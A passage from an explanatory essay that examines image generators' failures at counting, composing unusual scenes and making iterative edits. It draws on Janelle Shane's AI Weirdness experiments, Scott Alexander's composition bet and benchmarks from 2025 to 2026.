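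Their tests of nine generators fit this idea without proving it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect count, prompts that asked for a grid averaged 0.45, while prompts for a random arrangement averaged 0.32. But merging can't explain pictures with too many objects. Pictures with the right total can also be wrong. For their prompt "3 ginger kittens and 2 grey kittens", some pictures had five kittens in the wrong mix of colours.

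The newest commercial models still fail on hard versions of the task. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) used deliberately difficult prompts, such as one that needs 35 objects, and gave credit only when a picture met every hard requirement. On "quantity and precision", which also covers exact angles and instrument readings, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 17.1 out of 100. OpenAI's scores rose from 2.7 for GPT-Image-1 to 5.2 for GPT-Image-2 and 13.2 for GPT-Image-2.5.

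GPT-6 Astra, a language model that drew each picture by writing a program, scored 40.8, though its pictures were less attractive. Writing a program probably helped its score, because a program can repeat an instruction exactly 35 times. GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 13.2 to 24.3 when another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts.

Software graded the GenOlympiad pictures, so small differences between models may not mean much. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic graders with human counts for requests of two to six things. Every grader setup showed a smaller gap between two generators than people had found. When the researchers added a third generator, all four setups they tried reversed the human ranking of two models. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human count on only about 60% of the countable pictures of clover leaves.

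Image generators also still produce malformed objects. When Abdoli and colleagues tested four commercial systems on 48 hard prompts, the two best performers, Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2, lost points mainly for miscounts and malformed shapes, such as fused parts or extra limbs. The drawing and counting problems in Shane's kitten pictures are not completely solved, but it now takes much harder prompts to provoke them.

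### The missing porcupine

In August 2022, Shane tested whether DALL-E 2 shared common mistakes about the sizes of animals. Her post *How to disappear a platypus* begins with kiwis, which many people imagine as small although they are about the size of a chicken. DALL-E 2 drew them tiny, and even smaller beside a kiwi fruit.

She next asked for a hedgehog with a porcupine, which is much larger. Some pictures did have two animals of different sizes, but she saw only hedgehogs, apart from one unexplained dog. Putting the porcupine first in the prompt didn't help. DALL-E 2 did draw a recognisable porcupine when she asked for one alone, so the problem came from asking for the two animals together.

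When Shane asked DALL-E 2 for a beaver and a platypus, she got only beavers, or rough approximations of them. She then asked for a platypus alone and got the worst attempt at a living mammal that she had seen from DALL-E 2. In some pictures it had no bill. Pairing the animals may have made things worse, but DALL-E 2 could barely draw a platypus to begin with.

Shane thought these systems make unusual things more ordinary. Large birds become smaller, mammals with beaks lose them, and two different animals become two of the same. Her January 2021 post had a milder example from OpenAI's own pictures for the first DALL-E. The prompt put a cat beside the bed in a loft bedroom, but the cat was often on the bed. Shane thought this happened because DALL-E could more easily make pictures like the online pictures it was trained on. OpenAI had used CLIP's ranking to choose these pictures, but this had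 not removed the mistake.

The idea fits the missing bill well, but it doesn't predict which animals will vanish. Shane found that the okapi, an uncommon forest relative of the giraffe, resisted disappearing. The errors with the kiwis may also have a more specific cause. DALL-E 2 did not reliably preserve the relative sizes of two objects when Ramesh and colleagues had it rebuild existing pictures from CLIP's numbers.

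### The giraffe without spots

In 2023, Shane found a similar problem in programs that describe pictures in words. A plain brown giraffe was born at Brights Zoo in Tennessee on 31 July. The last known giraffe without spots before it was probably one born in Tokyo in 1972, so pictures of such giraffes were very rare online. In *ai vs a giraffe with no spots*, Shane showed a photo of the calf to two programs with public demonstrations, MMICL and InstructBLIP.

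MMICL kept describing a giraffe beside a fence, even after Shane told it about the missing spots. InstructBLIP once seemed to succeed by describing the brown coat as rare, but it did not repeat this when she asked again. Another time it described the giraffe as wearing a coat. It answered "striped" when she asked whether the giraffe was "striped, spotted, or plain", and "spotted" when she put that option first.

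Shane repeated the questions with an ordinary baby giraffe and got the same range of answers, so even the one good answer probably had little to do with the calf's coat. She later told Scientific American that the program was "not really looking at the spots".

Shane gave three reasons: the programs do best on pictures they were trained on, they tend to give the most likely answer, and their makers show off the best results while she looks for the worst. The second reason explains "spotted" but not "striped", which is very unlikely for any giraffe. The order of the options seems to have affected the "striped" answer more than what giraffes usually look like. DALL-E 2 failed to draw a spotless giraffe when she asked for one.

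### How a subject drops out

Researchers were studying missing subjects in Stable Diffusion at about the same time. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) called the fault "catastrophic neglect". In one of its examples, the prompt included a blue cat and a bowl, but the image has only the bowl.

They explain this by attention, the part of the network that connects words to places in the picture. At each step, Stable Diffusion gives every patch of the picture a set of weights over the tokens in the prompt. The weights for a patch add up to 1, and a token with a high weight strongly influences that patch. But nothing ensures that every token has a high weight somewhere, and if "cat" doesn't have one in any patch, the picture has no cat.

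Chefer and colleagues tested a remedy that follows from this. They found the highest weight that each subject's token had anywhere in the picture, and treated the subject with the lowest of these as the most neglected. They adjusted the unfinished picture slightly to raise that subject's weight, and repeated this during the first 25 of 50 steps, because later steps no longer move objects. More of the requested subjects appeared, without retraining. That is good evidence for their account of Stable Diffusion, since changing the suspected cause changed the result.

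The account describes how a porcupine could go missing from Shane's pictures, but not why a second hedgehog would replace it. Her own explanation covers the replacement but gives no mechanism. Both may be partly right, although DALL-E 2 uses the prompt differently from Stable Diffusion, and nobody seems to have tested her animal pairs this way.

### Unusual requests since 2025

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has repeated the same odd requests over several years. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), he gave ChatGPT 17 prompts that he had used in November 2024, many of them first written for DALL-E 2 in 2022. He allowed three tries at each prompt, and after a wrong picture he described the problem and asked again.

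In November 2024, when ChatGPT still sent its prompts to DALL-E 3, it failed on 11 of the 17 prompts. In July 2025, after the move to native image generation, it failed on four. It got at least ten right on the first try, including a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge, both of which it had previously failed three times in a row. A rabbit with human ears took two tries and a violin with flat metal strings took three, so someone who keeps the first picture would see more failures than the final score suggests.

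In some of the failures, ChatGPT still tended towards the ordinary object. Asked for an aeroplane with eagle's wings, it added them but kept the normal wings too. Asked for a bicycle with no wheels, it first drew one with a front wheel, and the chain was still wrong on the third try. The coffee cup with many holes is a more debatable failure. It did have holes, but Davis rejected it because the coffee would have leaked out. ChatGPT agreed, offered to add a solid inner lining, and then drew a cup with no visible lining. It also failed on the one new prompt, a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly aligned.

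Davis used only a small set of prompts, but larger tests from 2026 gave similar results. GenOlympiad has a category for scenes that contradict common knowledge, such as a football team celebrating because it came last. GPT-Image-1 scored 7.0 in this category, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 23.0 and Nano Banana Pro scored 27.8. In Abdoli's test, Ideogram 3.0 in particular often left out things the prompt requested. One prompt described a mailbox shaped like a car, with the address "1118 PRINTERY RD." on its sign. All four systems spelled the address correctly, but FLUX.2 and Ideogram 3.0 drew an ordinary mailbox on wheels.

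## Did a good demonstration predict what a user would get?

In January 2021, Shane could judge DALL-E only by the pictures on OpenAI's announcement page. She noted that for each prompt the page showed the best 32 of 512 pictures, as ranked by CLIP. OpenAI disclosed this and said that nobody had picked pictures by hand, except for the thumbnails and standalone images. Still, readers can learn little from such a display about what a single attempt will produce.

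### What 32 pictures out of 512 can show

Suppose one picture in ten is right for a given prompt. About 51 of the 512 are then right, and a perfect ranker can fill all 32 places with them. A user who makes one picture has a 10% chance of getting a right one. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The user therefore has a 65% chance of at least one right picture in ten tries, and needs 22 tries for the chance to pass 90%.

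| Success rate per picture | Right pictures among 512 | Right pictures in the display, with a perfect ranker | Chance of at least one in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 10 of 32 | 18% |
| 6.25% | 32 | 32 of 32 | 48% |
| 10% | 51 | 32 of 32 | 65% |
| 50% | 256 | 32 of 32 | 99.9% |

With a perfect ranker, the display looks the same for a generator that fails 15 times in 16 as for one that never fails.

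CLIP ranked images imperfectly, and some of the displays contained plenty of mistakes. One prompt gave DALL-E the top half of a red teapot and called for a broken bottom half. Some of the results were in pieces, but others looked melted or had extra handles and spouts. A prompt for a teapot "in tiny size" sometimes produced several small teapots, a crock pot or something like a curling stone. Unless CLIP ranked the wrong pictures higher, single tries at these prompts would have failed at least as often as the displays suggest, so failures in a selected display are better evidence of what a user would get than successes are.

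People at OpenAI had also chosen the prompts, which Shane said were all about animals, food and household items. OpenAI said the pictures improved when a prompt included repetition or specified professional quality, which intrigued Shane. A user who typed only "a giraffe" might have got something worse than the giraffes on the page.

### Rewording the prompt

That summer, Shane tried such phrases on CLIP+VQGAN, which she could run herself. Adding "amazing awesome and epic" to the prompt "a herd of sheep grazing on a lush green hillside" made the picture noticeably better. Asking for the style of Disney gave dramatic colours and sheep that looked like bundles of cloth. "Award winning National Geographic Photography" gave handsome cliffs, with sheep that looked like people crawling under green blankets. The most effective phrase, which she said she hated, was "dramatic atmospheric ultra high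 definition free desktop wallpaper". It gave realistic mountains and hills in dramatic light, but still no recognisable sheep.

The wallpaper phrase also improved Shane's pictures of a car on a desert road in Monument Valley. Without it, she got a background textured like bricks and three bluish rectangles that resembled old flip phones. Adding the phrase produced an unmistakable red landscape with a butte rising above mist, although the road was a twisted ribbon and the cars were shiny lumps. She pointed out that the same algorithm could make both pictures, and that the poor one counted as the better match until she changed the prompt. CLIP had learned from both good and bad pictures, so a plain prompt didn't specify a good one.

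Failures are harder to interpret because a bad picture may come from the prompt's wording rather than a limit of the generator. But in both tests, the extra words improved the scenery, while the sheep, the cars and the road were still wrong.

Rewording a prompt could also add a new fault. Shane's first toaster was a lumpy object with corners made of toast and one tired cartoon eye. When she asked for a chrome toaster instead, the Google Chrome logo appeared in the reflections, and she doubted she could get one without it. "Chrome" is an ordinary word for a metal finish, so a user would have had no reason to expect the logo.

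### Revising the picture

By May 2024, users could ask ChatGPT to change a picture it had just made with DALL-E 3. The AI Weirdness post *An exercise in frustration* opens with an anonymous Facebook story about an art director who hired people to make pictures with AI and found they couldn't make minor revisions. Shane found this easy to believe and described her own attempts.

Shane asked for a closed box with a tyrannosaurus completely hidden inside. She got a plausible cardboard box with air holes, but it was only knee-high and had a row of meaningless symbols along the bottom. She used a masked edit to replace the symbols with a tyrannosaurus silhouette and the word "DANGER". The word was spelled correctly in red, but the dinosaur beside it had a skinny neck and faced away from it. She asked for a heavier animal facing the word. The dinosaur turned round, but the word was now on its other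 side, the letters were black and the lower jaw looked like a club. When she asked for red letters and a lighter jaw, the dinosaur covered part of the word. When she asked for the two to be side by side, the letters were on top of the dinosaur, which had become a blob.

Shane told ChatGPT that this was perfect and asked it to keep everything the same but make the box big enough for a tyrannosaurus. This time she did not restrict the change to one area. The new crate was much taller, but it was made of different materials and stood in a slightly different room. It also had a far better tyrannosaurus than any of the masked edits had, above the misspelled label "Tyrannosauris".

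The same thing happened with a picture of a giraffe on the *Great British Bakeoff*. Shane erased the counter and asked for one deep cherry pie with intricate latticework. By the fifth revision there were four flat pies, each with a worse lattice than the first, and the giraffe had a human hand. She then asked ChatGPT to keep the picture exactly the same but show hard rain outside the tent. It returned a different scene on a clear, starry night, with a deep pie and a neatly braided lattice.

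In a third series, Shane asked for a deer in a grocery store and then for a fawn instead. After five revisions to fix its spots and shadows, the fawn looked flat and pasted on, the shelves had lost their detail, and a ceiling light came down into the floor, according to the image descriptions on AI Weirdness.

Shane concluded that "every time", a revision either starts the picture over or makes it more and more of a disaster. That is too strong, since her first masked edit replaced the symbols with a correctly spelled warning. One would expect the restarts, because ChatGPT sent DALL-E 3 a new prompt for a new picture. The crate and the pie show that DALL-E 3 could draw a decent tyrannosaurus and a neat lattice, but it drew them after she had stopped asking for them, which didn't help someone who wanted them in a particular picture.

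### Editing models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models restart much less. *EdiVal-Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested each model on 572 photographs, with three instructions in a row, such as removing a door or turning a white aeroplane blue, each applied to the result of the one before. Software checked whether the model had followed the instructions and how closely everything else still resembled the original, on a scale of 0 to 100. The table gives results for four models, including later ones that the team added up to March 2026. The fourth column is calculated from the second and shows the share of three-edit chains that would be fully correct if every edit succeeded as often as the first.

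| Model | First edit correct | All three correct | All three, if each matched the first | Resemblance of unedited parts after three edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 73.1% | 38.4% | 39.1% | 75.5 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 75.2% | 40.1% | 42.5% | 88.5 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 73.9% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 88.6 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit (open) | 72.9% | 22.6% | 38.7% | 78.0 |

For the three commercial models, the third and fourth columns are nearly the same. Their later edits failed barely more often than their first, and the fall to about 40% comes from making three edits that each had a one-in-four chance of failing. Shane's dinosaur differs because each attempt left a worse image for the next one to repair. Qwen-Image-Edit does show that kind of decline.

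A user can also retry. If a model gets 75% of edits right, someone who spots each mistake and allows up to three tries per edit would finish all three edits about 95% of the time. This estimate is optimistic, because a model that fails an edit once is probably more likely than average to fail it again. Some of the failures may also be mistakes by the scoring software, which agreed with human raters on 81% of edits, while the raters agreed with one another on 85.5%.

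Another test had better results. In *MTEdit*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), an AI judge scored edits from 0 to 10. Between the first edit and the fourth, Nano Banana Pro's average fell from 9.75 to 9.53 for following instructions and from 9.79 to 9.06 for keeping the rest of the picture unchanged. GPT Image 2 fell from 8.72 to 7.82 on the second measure. Once either score dropped below 6, every later edit in that chain counted as zero, so with averages this high, only a few chains can have failed early. The two tests don't settle how often an edit works, because the instructions were different and the judge in *MTEdit* may have been more lenient. Both show, however, that a request to change one thing no longer normally produces an entirely new picture.

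Results still deteriorate over long sessions. In *Banana100* (2026), Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues told Nano Banana Pro to copy a picture exactly, then to copy the result, and so on for 100 rounds. After about 5 to 10 rounds, the noise was obvious and the model was failing simple instructions. Telling it to remove the noise didn't preserve the picture. In another test, the researchers asked it to add one fruit to a table each round, and it sometimes replaced a fruit instead, for example a papaya with a watermelon.

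*On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny, 2026) traces the problem to training. Developers train editing models on clean pictures, but from the second edit onwards a model works from its own output, which contains small errors. When the researchers trained three open models on pictures the models had already copied several times, long editing sessions succeeded more often and the pictures degraded less. This is good evidence for their explanation, at least for open models.

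*Visual Generation in the New Era* also reports that Nano Banana redraws the whole page even when the user asks to change only one of four panels, so the other three pick up noise as well. The survey recommends marking the areas that should stay the same and copying them back from the earlier version. A masked edit already leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, which is why Shane's box stayed intact while the dinosaur on it melted.

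All of these instructions state plainly what to change. For *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 tasks in which the model has to work out the change itself, such as showing the result of a chemical reaction or drawing the way through a maze. A picture counted as correct only if it got full marks for reasoning, for keeping everything else the same and for looking plausible. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst did best, scoring 56.6%, compared with 31.8% for GPT-Image-1. On tasks with three to five linked instructions, it scored 39%. The leading models lost most of their marks on reasoning and already scored well on preservation and plausibility, so their wrong answers can look as finished as right ones.

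### A bet with ten tries

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter $100 that image generators would soon combine the parts of a scene correctly. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. The best generator available on 1 June 2025 would make ten pictures for each of five prompts, which included an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of its ten pictures was correct in every detail, and Alexander needed three successes to win.

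DALL-E 2 got none of the five prompts right. It usually drew the right things but combined them in a more ordinary way, such as putting the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. In September 2022 Alexander said he had won the bet with Google's Imagen, but outside graders credited it with only one prompt. In January 2024 they credited DALL-E 3 with two. Alexander credited Imagen 3 with only three, based on pictures from December 2024, because the raven picture was not stained glass and the fox had no lipstick. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong post, had credited it with four. On the final day of the bet, GPT-4o got all five right, each on the first try. The judge accepted an orange-looking basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

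The rule on tries made the bet easier to win than it sounds. A generator that is right 10% of the time has a 65% chance of passing each prompt, and so about a 77% chance of passing at least three of five, which would have won Alexander the bet. GPT-4o did much better by getting all five right on the first try, which a generator with a 10% success rate would do once in 100,000 attempts. But a generator with a 70% success rate would do it about one time in six, so five pictures can't show that GPT-4o was nearly always right.

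The bet also used five specific prompts, which had been public for three years. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won, but argued that developers could have trained on the prompts and that success on them did not show general mastery. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had already published a failure of his own, from a prompt that combined a fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, he replied that his post had dealt with Marcus's objections.

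Training on the published prompts can't fully explain the improvement. Marcus himself found GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2, and it correctly drew a nightclub scene with a scientist balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee. Marcus's own prompt is also far harder than any of the five, with several deliberately abnormal bodies in one scene. Both results make sense if GPT-4o had become good at scenes with a few unusual relations but still failed when a prompt contained many.

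### Objections to Shane's method

Shane also selects her pictures, but AI Weirdness readers know that she prefers the glitchy and broken ones. She made far more sheep pictures than she had room to show. The arithmetic for OpenAI's display also applies to failures. If a generator is right 90% of the time, ten tries will produce at least one failure 65% of the time, and a blogger who publishes only that failure will make a fairly good generator look hopeless. Shane called her gibberish tests "anything but systematic", and nobody can work out a failure rate from most of her posts.

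A single clear failure on an ordinary request refutes the claim that a generator will do whatever it is asked, however many successes went unpublished. Testing the claim that it usually succeeds requires the number of tries, which Shane sometimes gives. DALL-E 2, for example, got the spelling of Arby's wrong 10 times out of 10. A generator that could spell it a quarter of the time would do that badly only about 6% of the time. The dinosaur series is similarly informative because Shane describes the whole run of revisions, not only the blob at the end.

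Shane's requests are harder to defend as a sample of what people want, since few users need a picture of an invisible tyrannosaurus. But the steps that failed were adding a label, enlarging a box and changing the weather, which are all ordinary revisions.

The most serious objection to relying on Shane's results is their age. She tested DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, and later models do many things those two could not. ChatGPT failed on most of Davis's odd prompts in November 2024 but on only four of the 17 in July 2025, which is a good reason not to quote Shane's results as facts about current systems.

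### Tasks that need a correct answer

Shane told Scientific American, more broadly, that anything for which a correct answer is important is "not a good use for generative AI". She was talking about text as well as pictures, and her examples included computer-written mushroom guides with dangerous advice. She explained that training rewards a model for answers that sound correct and are probable, but nothing fundamental ties those answers to the facts. She allowed for uses where some inaccuracy does little harm, such as voicemail transcripts, and praised drug discovery, where researchers test the computer's suggestions in a laboratory.

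A result in Banana100 supports her. In one run, Tang and colleagues asked for an eighth apple on a table that had seven. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model counted seven apples and confirmed a new total of eight, but the picture still had seven. This happened three consecutive times, and then the model added a whole row of apples. The model was also slow to report noise in its pictures. Its summaries first mentioned it after an average of 20 to 37 rounds, depending on the picture, long after people could see it.

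Her statement is too broad as a general rule, though. Training for probable answers has not kept error rates fixed. When Marcus defended his record on Astral Codex Ten, a commenter replied that current models handle all the examples he had once used to show that GPT-2 was unreliable. Shane's own drug example concerns a task where correctness matters a lot. It works because the laboratory catches the bad suggestions, so how easily someone can check an answer may be a better guide than how important it is to get it right. A reader who needs a labelled diagram to learn the parts of an engine can't check the labels, while anyone can check a picture of eight apples by counting them.

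Software can do some of the checking. FLUX.2 Klein 9B, an open model, got 12.9% of Yang and colleagues' editing tasks right. They added a language model to plan each edit, ordinary drawing tools to make exact changes, and a second language model to check the result and return mistakes for correction. This raised the score to 48.0% without retraining. Gemini-3-Flash, the model that checked the results, also scored two of the benchmark's three criteria, so part of the gain may come from fixing only the mistakes that model detects. The full system still completed only 28% of the tasks with several linked instructions.
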